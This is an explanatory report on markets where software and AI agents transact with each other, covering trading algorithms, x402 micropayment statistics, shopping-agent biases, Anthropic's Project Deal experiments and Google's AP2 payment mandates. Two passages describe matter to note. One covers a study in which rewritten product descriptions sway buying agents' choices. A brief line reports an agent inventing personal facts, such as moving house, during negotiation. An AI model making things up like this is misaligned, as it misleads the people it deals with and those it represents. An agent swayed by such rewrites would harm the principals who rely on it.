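# Roles for Humans in Markets Where Software Agents Transact Mainly with Each Other

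## What these markets are and how much trade runs without people

A growing share of buying and selling takes place between computer programs. Programs send a large part of the orders on stock and futures exchanges, and the exchanges' computers match them. Airlines and online shops use programs to reset their prices. Since 2025, programs that run on language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have also started to pay for data, computing time, advertising and occasionally flights. People set these programs up, fund them and deal with any problems afterward, but a great many of the deals go through without a person approving them.

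### Who decides in a purchase

A *software agent* is a program that makes or accepts offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its *principal*. A *trading algorithm* is an older type of software agent that follows coded or statistical rules to place orders or set prices. An *AI agent* is a newer type that runs on a language model and plans and acts from instructions in ordinary language. In an *agent-to-agent transaction*, software makes the decisions for both the buyer and the seller.

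How much a person is involved in a purchase varies, and one example can show the range. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her AI agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The money has to cover advertising space, images, music and a script. The $400 limit is a simple *mandate*, a recorded grant of authority specifying what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. The agent might find a photograph in an online picture library, where a pricing algorithm offers a licence for $12.

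With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. The agent prepares the order, and the library gets no money until the woman sees the picture and price on her phone and presses a button. With a *human on the loop*, software acts alone while a person watches and can intervene. The agent pays the $12 immediately, and the purchase appears on a list she has open. If something on the list looks odd, she can freeze the budget, but she will already have bought the picture. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody approves or watches the agent's actions. She writes the brief and sets the limit, and the next thing she sees is either a finished campaign or a half-finished one with no budget left.

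She chose the goal and the limit in every version, so "the loop" describes only her part in the single purchase. In the version with the button, she makes the buying decision and the agent only prepares the deal, so strictly it is not an agent-to-agent transaction. The boundary between watching and not watching is also soft, because she leaves the loop once she stops reading the list, even though the software hasn't changed.

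### Three settings

Financial exchanges have the longest experience of software trading with software. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers and matches buyers with sellers, best price first. A pension fund that wants to sell 200,000 shares can hand the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small pieces and sells them over the day to avoid pushing the price down. Many of the pieces go to the algorithms of market makers, firms that quote a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell and earn the difference. The fund manager decides to sell, but neither she nor anyone at the market makers decides on any of the hundreds of individual trades that follow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that the fastest of these programs respond in fractions of a second. At that speed, a person on the trading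 desk can at best be "on the loop", supervising the programs without approving each trade.

The official estimates of how much trading works this way are old. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote in 2010 that estimates of high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, were typically half of American share volume or more. This understates automation because it omits the slower execution algorithms used by pension funds and similar investors. For futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date), staff of the US futures regulator studied trades at the Chicago exchange group CME from late 2012 to late 2014. They found automated systems on at least one side of roughly 80% of the volume in currency futures, 67% in interest-rate futures and 62% in equity futures, against 38% in agricultural products. Because these figures include trades with software on only one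 side, they are upper limits on agent-to-agent trading in those years. Newer figures of 60 to 75% for American shares circulate widely, mostly without a published method. It seems safe to think that software takes part in well over half of the trading in large equity and financial futures markets, but the share with software on both sides is lower and much less certain.

The second setting is automated price-setting, where usually only the seller uses software. A program checks rivals' prices, stock levels or the time left before a flight departs, and changes the listed price. The buyer is typically a person who never learns that the price was different an hour ago. Sellers' programs can still affect each other without trading. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon who were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology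 text. One seller's program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program kept setting its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody reset it. When the buyer also uses a program, price-setting becomes agent-to-agent trade.

AI agents have begun to make payments in two different ways. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, research that Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis, calls them "macro" and "micro" commerce. In macro commerce, an agent buys for a person, for example by booking a flight or managing a subscription. The amounts are typical of consumer purchases, and the payments run over ordinary cards. In micro commerce, one piece of software pays another, often for a single database query or a slice of computing time, and the price is usually well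 under a dollar. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, draws nearly the same line in remarks that BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports. It recommends card networks for agent payments that a consumer starts, and stablecoins (digital tokens with a value tied to a currency) for payments between machines. Both companies earn money from the payment systems they recommend, but their reasoning is supported by the fact that a fixed card fee can exceed the whole price of a five-cent query.

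The payment method is a poor test of the kind of purchase, so it is more useful to ask whether a consumer started the purchase. Roberts reports that Mastercard built its tool for agents on x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it, and that x402 can carry a card payment as easily as a stablecoin.

### Counting the payments

The machine-to-machine side leaves public records, because most x402 payments settle on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses such ledgers, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto company Coinbase, between the protocol's launch in May 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. In mid-2025 the total was about 1,500. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* cautions that the 138 million are payments, not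 users or dollars. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. The most common size was between one and ten cents.

Typically, a developer puts stablecoins into a wallet, and the agent spends them on fresh web data, a security check of some code or an answer from a stronger AI model, without asking for approval each time. Developers increasingly appear to fund wallets with a purpose in mind. Grigera Naón reports that in late 2025 the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after it was first funded. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had fallen to 18 minutes. Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes the refills as a sign of use beyond one-off trials.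 That is fair, but the calculation covers only wallets that paid on at least two different days, so it leaves out people who tried paying this way once and gave up.

The dollar totals are small compared with the number of payments. Visa and Artemis counted $15.0 million across 109.6 million x402 payments up to 21 April 2026, after removing the wash trades and test payments they could identify. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Noah Hodge of TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics firm, found $52.7 million across 198.9 million payments on three networks before filtering any out.

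| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | Base, May 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | – | – |
| Visa | x402 to 21 April 2026, less identified wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | about 14 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026, unfiltered | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | about 26 cents |

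The averages in the table are total value divided by the number of payments. Visa's text gives the average as "a fraction of a cent", which is inconsistent with its totals. The averages are above ten cents although nearly nine in ten payments are below that, so a minority of larger payments must account for most of the value. If payment sizes on all three networks are distributed as they are on Base, payments of ten cents or less make up at most a third of Hodge's $52.7 million.

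Hodge wanted to know who was paying, but a script that fetches the same weather data every hour and an AI agent that decides it needs weather data leave identical records. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. He then applied two tests. The permissive one keeps any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict one also requires that the pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. About 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $1.9 million over sixteen months, passes the permissive test, and 0.6%, or roughly $150,000, passes the strict one.

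Both tests classify a payer that always pays the same price as a script. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss AI agents with a single job, so 7.5% is not a firm upper limit. But that assumption alone can't explain the gap between his figures and the headline figure of 138 million. The Chainalysis evidence on wallets doesn't separate AI agents from scripts, since scheduled scripts also need regular refills. The 138 million should be read as a count of automated payments. A script that buys data for its owner is also a software agent, and nobody approves its purchases, so the count is relevant to how much trade runs without people. It is weak evidence of how much of that trade involves AI agents, and it doesn't measure what anyone gained.

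For purchases that a consumer starts, the figures mostly cover shoppers' intentions and sellers' preparations. Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that about one in four online shoppers plan to begin their holiday shopping on an AI platform, though that doesn't mean they will let the platform pay. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 61% of senior marketing leaders had changed their web content to make it easier for machines to read, and 30% had designed a way for agents to buy.

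### What one trade is worth

Economists measure the gain from a trade by its *surplus*, which is the sum of the buyer's surplus (the buyer's valuation minus the price) and the seller's surplus (the price minus the seller's cost). In the example of the $12 photograph, suppose the granola maker would pay up to $20 and one extra licence costs the library $3. Her surplus is $20 − $12 = $8, the library's is $12 − $3 = $9, and the total is $17.

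If her agent bargains the price down to $10, she gains $10 and the library gains $7, so the total is still $17. As long as the same picture goes to the same buyer, haggling only moves money from one side to the other. That matters a good deal to whoever has the weaker agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect unequal access to good agents to widen inequality.

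The total gain changes when an agent makes a bad deal or misses a good one. An agent told to spend no more than $10 on any picture will refuse a $12 licence, losing $17 of possible gain. If an agent misreads the brief and licenses a photograph of a chocolate cake, which is worth nothing to the woman who wants the picture, she loses $12 and the library gains $9, a net loss of $3. Payment records don't distinguish this purchase from a good one, because they don't show that the right picture is worth $20 to her.

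### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for what happens when many such deals link up. They use *sandbox economy* to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and they classify these economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox economy is *intentional* if somebody built it for a purpose, such as safe experiments, and *emergent* if it grew up as a side effect of many people adopting the technology. Its *permeability* is the extent to which events inside it influence the outside world and vice versa. A laboratory in which agents trade play money for imaginary goods is intentional and nearly impermeable.

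The paper argues that, without deliberate change, the world is heading for an agent economy that is emergent (unplanned) and permeable (connected to the human economy). It concedes that in its full form this amounts to AI agents simply taking part in the ordinary economy. "Sandbox" is an odd word for that, but the paper keeps it because it makes the alternatives visible. The x402 payments fit the description fairly well. Coinbase introduced the protocol, but no one planned the market that has grown on it. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money was USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar, so when an agent wastes money, someone loses dollars.

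Permeability worries them because a collapse among AI agents could reach people who had never used one. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, which they attribute to trading algorithms reacting to one another. They look for partial barriers, since a completely sealed market would deliver nothing to the outside and so be useless. One idea is a special currency for agents, with some human oversight where it is exchanged for ordinary money. Stock exchanges already have something comparable in the *circuit breaker*, a rule that pauses a whole market when prices move too far too fast.

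The framework is less clear about who could put up such barriers. The paper describes permeability both as a design variable that people can control and as a collective property that no single actor controls. For example, Amazon has blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta, from its retail site, according to Digiday. Amazon is a large retailer, but Muse can still shop elsewhere. Changing how far the whole agent economy touches the human one would take many firms acting together, or a government.

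### Four senses of "necessary"

People who argue over whether the granola maker must approve a $12 purchase can mean different things by "must", and different arguments would settle the question for each meaning.

Some human roles are necessary by definition, however good the software becomes. A software agent acts on behalf of a principal, and if that principal is a firm, the firm has owners and managers. Surplus also depends on a person who values what is traded, such as someone for whom the photograph is worth $20. These roles can require almost no involvement, since a person who forgot years ago that their agent exists is still its principal.

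Other roles exist because the law requires them, so legislatures can create or abolish them. European Union rules oblige investment firms to have staff monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, regardless of how well the staff do it. The law is much less clear when AI agents shop. Visa notes that after a bad purchase, the merchant, the model's developer, the agent's platform or the user who gave it the job could each be to blame, and that there are few precedents for deciding among them.

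A role may also be necessary because people do it better or more cheaply than software. The granola maker knows what her customers laugh at, and she can photograph the bar on her own kitchen table. Any such advantage depends on what the software can currently do and what it costs, so claims about it need evidence, which goes out of date.

Finally, people may choose to keep a role even where an agent would do as well. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an AI agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, and 41% said they would not do it at all. Among early adopters, 62% said they would. Walmart lets each customer decide how much to delegate by capping an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. But shoppers can influence the permeability of the agent economy only collectively, through common rules.

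## Telling an agent what you want, and what is lost on the way

The granola maker's $400 limit sets how much her agent may spend, but her brief only partly specifies which photograph to buy. She might ask for a cheerful outdoor picture and forget to add that a rival's advertisements already feature a picnic blanket. A human assistant who had worked with her for a year would know that, but an AI agent has only the brief and fills in the rest with whatever its model tends to choose.

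### Why instructions run out

Economists know this problem from contracts, which have gaps because nobody can write down what each party should do in every possible circumstance. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that a person's instructions to an AI agent have gaps too, because there are far too many possible choices to specify in advance.

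In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish two ways preferences can be lost. Under *articulation limits*, people can't state their preferences fully or consistently. Ranking everything on Netflix, for example, would be impractical even for someone who could in principle do it. Under *synthesis limits*, a person states a preference and the agent misreads it or makes something up. Better models should reduce synthesis errors. They help less with articulation limits because the person never gave the agent the missing information, though an agent that can see past purchases may guess some of it.

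The gap between what a person wants and what she tells her agent is much wider for some deals than for others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to know only how she would trade one against the other. The buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and many other things, and small errors in describing each can add up. The researchers therefore expect people to hand over simple choices first.

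Some agents also have divided loyalties, because they serve developers, platforms or advertisers as well as the user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these other parties "shadow principals". Even a perfectly loyal agent would have to fill gaps in the user's instructions.

### Worse purchases and misleading prices

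Hadfield and Koh trace two distortions to these gaps. In the first, the agent buys a set of goods that the person who delegated would not have chosen at the given prices, which has the same effect as if she had made a mistake.

The second distortion affects everybody in the market. Prices normally reflect what people want. If more people want oat bars, the price tends to rise and bakers make more of them. When agents do the buying, prices respond to the agents' choices and may stop reflecting how much people want one thing relative to another. According to Hadfield and Koh, this does not happen if markets are large, so that each consumer has little effect on the price, and the agents' mistakes are independent of one another and average to zero. The first distortion remains even when both conditions hold.

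A made-up example shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose 1,000 people each send an agent to buy a box of granola bars. The granola maker and a rival both charge $6 a box. Half prefer her bars and half prefer the rival's. Everyone values the preferred box at $10 and the other at $8, so an agent that buys the wrong box costs its principal $2.

In the first version, people use many different agents, and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of confusing the two boxes, independently of the rest. About 100 people get the wrong box and lose $200 in total. Roughly 50 of the mistakes go each way, so both makers still sell about 500 boxes. Sales vary a little by chance (the standard deviation is about 9.5 boxes), but neither maker has a reason to change prices or output.

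In the second version, everyone uses a copy of the same model, which tends to pick whichever box the shop lists first, and that happens to be the rival's. Again 100 people get the wrong box and lose $200 between them, but this time all of them wanted the granola maker's bars. The rival sells 600 boxes and she sells 400. She concludes that people like her bars less and bakes fewer. The rival finds he can raise his price to $6.50. The 500 people who wanted his bars, and whose agents bought the right box, now pay $250 more in total because other people's agents got it wrong.

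Adding shoppers helps only in the first version. With a million shoppers, the standard deviation grows to 300 boxes, but that is 0.06% of the 500,000 that each maker sells. In the second version, copies of the biased model still send 60% of the orders to the rival. Each shopper buys only one box in both versions, so the market is "large" in Hadfield and Koh's sense, and the problem comes entirely from the shared bias.

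Even when agents' mistakes are independent, they average to zero only if they cancel for each product. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people prefer the rival's bars, and agents again mix up the boxes at random one time in ten. Then 90 orders move to the granola maker by mistake and only 10 move away from her, so she sells 180 boxes though only 100 people want them. Random mix-ups therefore inflate sales of the less popular product.

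An agent's bias can also benefit buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which the gap between people's preferences and their agents' choices lowers market prices, and consumers can be better off even after accounting for their agents' mistakes. Who gains depends on the direction of real agents' biases, so finding out requires experiments.

### What shopping agents favour

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. An AI agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to pick one product for a person who hadn't "specified particular requirements". The instruction was deliberately vague, so the results show how a model chooses when the person it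 acts for hasn't said what they want. The main results cover Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

When the instruction named a budget, a colour or a brand, these models almost never got it wrong. They did worse when they had to notice an advantage for themselves. In one test the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%. Errors fell when the differences in price or rating were larger.

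The models' choices also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

To find out why, the experimenters generated 500 random versions of the page for each category, shuffling positions and varying prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice, which scores each listing by adding up the contributions of its position, badges, price and other features. The chance that the agent picks a listing is *e* raised to that listing's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all eight listings. The table shows what happens to a listing that starts with a 10% chance. The first three rows come from Allouah and colleagues, and the last applies their estimates in the same way.

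| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price, so a shopper could pay much more because of page layout. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If shoppers used a mix of these models, the column biases would partly cancel, but the biases towards the top row and the "Overall Pick" badge would not, so Hadfield and Koh's second condition is not met.

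Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained. So a principal can partly correct an agent's preferences by describing her own, but she can't easily use instructions to stop it from reacting to the layout. Allouah and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, the form in which shops are likely to serve agents directly.

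Hadfield and Koh also warn that third parties might manipulate agents' choices. The same study tested a mild form of this, in which an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. The rest produced large gains, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for one phone cover. The average gain across all rewrites was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on which model was buying.

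People also favour products that are at the top of the page or have trust badges, as Allouah and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test human shoppers for comparison, so their results can't show that delegating makes purchases worse. The agents' sensitivity to price was within the range that other researchers have found for people. The speed at which a shared bias can change does look new, because human shoppers don't all change their habits at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, and market shares moved with it although the products were the same.

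*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that software lets a firm negotiate with suppliers it could not afford to deal with individually. The software's gains and systematic errors both multiply across those contracts.

### Project Deal

Unlike the mock shop, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real buyers and sellers. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long classified market for 69 of its San Francisco employees, all volunteers. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the instructions for a personal agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and bargained with one another in ordinary language on Slack, the company's chat system. Nobody signed off on the deals, and the agents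 couldn't consult the people they represented during a negotiation. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants learned about the difference, and which market was real, only after answering a survey. In the real market, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

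Because the two mixed markets assigned models at random, Anthropic could estimate what a stronger agent was worth. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. When the same item sold through Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Across all 161 items that sold at least twice in the four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median item cost $12, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly a fifth of the price of a typical purchase. Most of that money only moves between buyer and seller, and nobody lost it in the real market, which had no Haiku agents.

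Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. The prices people gave their agents in the interview may have mattered more than the tone they asked for, although people who named high prices may simply have had better things to sell.

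Participants with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Shown the results of all four markets without the models' names, 17 of them ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked their Haiku bundle higher. A difference of a few dollars is easy to overlook when one bundle contains a snowboard and the other contains books. The split could easily be chance, but 28 people are also too few to reliably detect a moderate preference for the Opus bundle, so it is safer to say that the disadvantage was hard to see than that nobody could see it.

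In other respects the market was an easy setting. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made both models, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle. Nobody was trying to trick anyone's agent. The price comparisons cover only deals that went through, so they may overstate the value of Opus if its agents were also better at finding good opportunities. The agents made things up as well. One mentioned moving into a new place, as if it were a person.

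### Who writes the instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that instructions matter a great deal. Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it. These agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. A seller without a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer without a deal could pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide and gained nothing if they didn't agree. Participants earned a bonus based on their two agents' average gain, and they could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.

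Everybody had the same car, the same fallback prices and the same goal, so the design removes differences of taste. The participants' characteristics still explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical representation of the text of their instructions explained 63%. If language models were neutral tools, only the randomness of the software should have caused variation. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same deal directly. Gender and personality helped to predict the results although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions, and some of these patterns were the reverse of those in the human negotiations. *Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective, and treats it as a possible new source of inequality.

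These results are in some tension with Project Deal, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the car experiment, upgrading the model made little difference and the writer of the instructions mattered a lot, while the reverse was true in Project Deal. The way the instructions were written may partly explain this. The car negotiators each wrote a complete strategy, tested it and had money at stake. The Anthropic employees answered questions from Claude, which probably evened out differences in skill. Anthropic also considered only whether the instructions called for aggression, which is a much coarser measure than the whole text.

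Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up from September, measured how well agents learned people's preferences from a short chat. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare their rankings with the agents'. An agent's ranking agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good. But ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would get 22 or 23 of them right, so the chat added only about five correct pairs.

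The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. So advice on how to haggle may matter less as models improve, but a better model can't replace information about the person.

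### When an agent should go back and ask

An agent can get more information by asking the person it acts for. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer to the people they represent. Hadfield and Koh treat this as a design choice, since somebody has to decide how agents fill gaps in their instructions and when they leave a choice to those people.

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the purchase. In the granola example, an agent that has no idea which box its principal prefers will guess wrong half the time, which costs her $1 on average, so an answer is worth $1 to her. If the agent is already 90% sure, an answer is worth 20 cents. Answering takes time and attention, so the agent should probably buy most groceries without asking but check with her before buying a house.

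When many shoppers use the same model, those who weigh only their own losses will ask too rarely. Each loses about a dollar from a wrong guess, but if the guesses are all wrong in the same direction, they also move prices for everyone else, and no single shopper has a reason to take that into account.

Questions also help only with gaps the agent can detect. An agent choosing between two books may be able to say it doesn't know which one its principal would like. But it gets no such warning when it favors products in the top row, and Allouah and colleagues found that instructions don't remove this bias. They think platforms may have to change how they lay out and rank products, and they suggest that developers publish profiles of their agents' biases so people can compare them.

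The timing of an agent's questions also matters. Anthropic has seen users of Claude Code, its programming agent, tune out repeated requests for approval, so it added a mode in which the agent shows its whole plan before it starts. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to exercise judgment most on overall strategy. For the granola maker, that could mean looking at three sample pictures on the first morning and saying which one feels like her brand. Her answer would guide every later purchase, unlike her approval of a single $12 licence.

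People who build AI agents often want the user to state a goal and the software to do everything else. Hadfield and Koh quote an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. That goal fits in a sentence, as does selling a house quickly at a good price. But everyone in the car experiment had the same one-sentence goal, and results differed widely depending on who had written the instructions. People who can't write good instructions can choose a stronger agent, but Project Deal suggests that they may not know when they have a weak one.

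When a purchase depends on taste or circumstances, the agent will need more than a stated goal. It will also need facts that its principal didn't think to mention. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned. The agent had understood his taste well, but it couldn't ask whether he already had one because the experiment allowed no contact once trading began.

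## How a person's permission becomes an agent's power to pay

When someone clicks "buy" on a shop's website, the shop, the card network and the bank all take the click as a sign that the cardholder agreed. When an agent places the order, there is no such click. Google, the card networks and several crypto firms have therefore built ways for a person to give an agent limited power to pay, and for the other parties to check that power. Most of these rely on *digital signatures*. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if any character of the file has changed.

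### Google's protocol changes hands

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* described three signed files: an intent mandate for the request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. Version 0.2 has only two types: the *Checkout Mandate*, which covers what the agent buys, and the *Payment Mandate*, which covers the money. Each can be *open*, meaning it lists conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning it applies to one finished basket.

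Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. The FIDO Alliance says a working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa will review AP2 together with Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard design. The finished standard may therefore differ from version 0.2, which the following steps describe.

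### When the buyer is at the checkout

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives each participant a role. The granola maker's *shopping agent* finds the photograph, and the picture library is the *merchant*. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds her card details, and a *merchant payment processor* collects the money for the library. The *trusted surface* is a screen that shows her what she is about to approve and records her consent. It can be part of the same app as the agent, but it must run on ordinary code with no language model, so that an agent's error can't change what she sees.

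If she is present, the $12 purchase goes like this:

1. The agent picks the photograph and goes to the checkout. The library signs a file listing the item, the price and the terms, which commits it to fulfilling the order.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate and passes both to the trusted surface.
3. The screen shows her the purchase and the price. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
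4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to her wallet. The wallet checks it and releases a *token*, a stand-in for her card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the library, which compares the mandate with its current cart and starts the payment.
6. The library's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout. The processor and the library then each sign a receipt.

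Both mandates contain a *hash* of the library's signed checkout, a short code computed from the checkout file. If the file changes, so does the code, so a thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for a different basket. The hash also protects her privacy, because the wallet learns that she is paying the library $12 but not which picture she chose. Anyone settling a dispute can later match the two mandates by their hashes.

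The signature in step 3 can come from her or from the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, she signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the library trusts. In the second, the company signs with its own key after its app has collected her approval, so the library relies on the company's statement that she agreed. The specification requires the company to keep that key out of the agent's reach, but the library has to trust that the company does.

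### When the buyer has gone

Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent. In the documentation's example, a buyer wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The agent first repeats back its understanding of her request. After she confirms it, the trusted surface signs open versions of both mandates, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can use them.

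She then leaves. When the agent finds something that seems to fit, the merchant signs a checkout as before. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against her conditions on items and shops, and the wallet checks the payment against her conditions on money.

| Signed file | Who signs if she is present | Who signs if she is away | What it proves |
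|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's checkout | Merchant | Merchant | The merchant offered these items at this price |
| Open mandates | Not needed | The buyer, or the agent's provider for her | She approved these conditions for this agent |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The buyer, or the provider for her | The agent | Someone with authority accepted this basket |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The buyer, or the provider for her | The agent | This amount may go to this merchant for this basket |
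| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor | Each of them accepted or rejected the purchase |

In the second case, no person has seen the final basket, so her protection depends on how well the conditions capture what she wants. The documentation's sample is an easy case. The agent has permission to buy one gold sneaker in a women's size 9 from one named shop for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. It buys the shoe for $199.

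The built-in conditions identify items by product number, so they can't express a description such as "a cheerful outdoor picture". The granola maker's agent could shortlist three pictures and ask her to accept any of them. It could also leave out the item condition and limit only the shop and the price. Developers can invent new kinds of condition, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it, so "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of seats. A merchant must also reject a purchase if it doesn't recognise one of the conditions. If it can't tell whether a basket meets them, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the basket herself.

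### x402

The x402 protocol has fewer steps and no mandates. Suppose the agent wants to buy a two-cent weather forecast before it schedules an outdoor advertisement. It requests the data, and the seller's server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price and the accepted forms of payment. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server then checks the payment, prepares the forecast, submits the payment to a blockchain and sends the data with a confirmation. According to Polygon's *How it works*, the exchange takes two round trips and requires no sign-up or contract.

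Many sellers leave the checking and the blockchain work to a third party called a *facilitator*, which, according to Cloudflare, never holds the money. An x402 package listed on Hex, a site that distributes software packages, settles a payment only after the server has handled the request successfully. This protects the buyer from paying for a request that crashes, but not from paying for a wrong forecast. The package also supports metered payments, where the charge depends on use.

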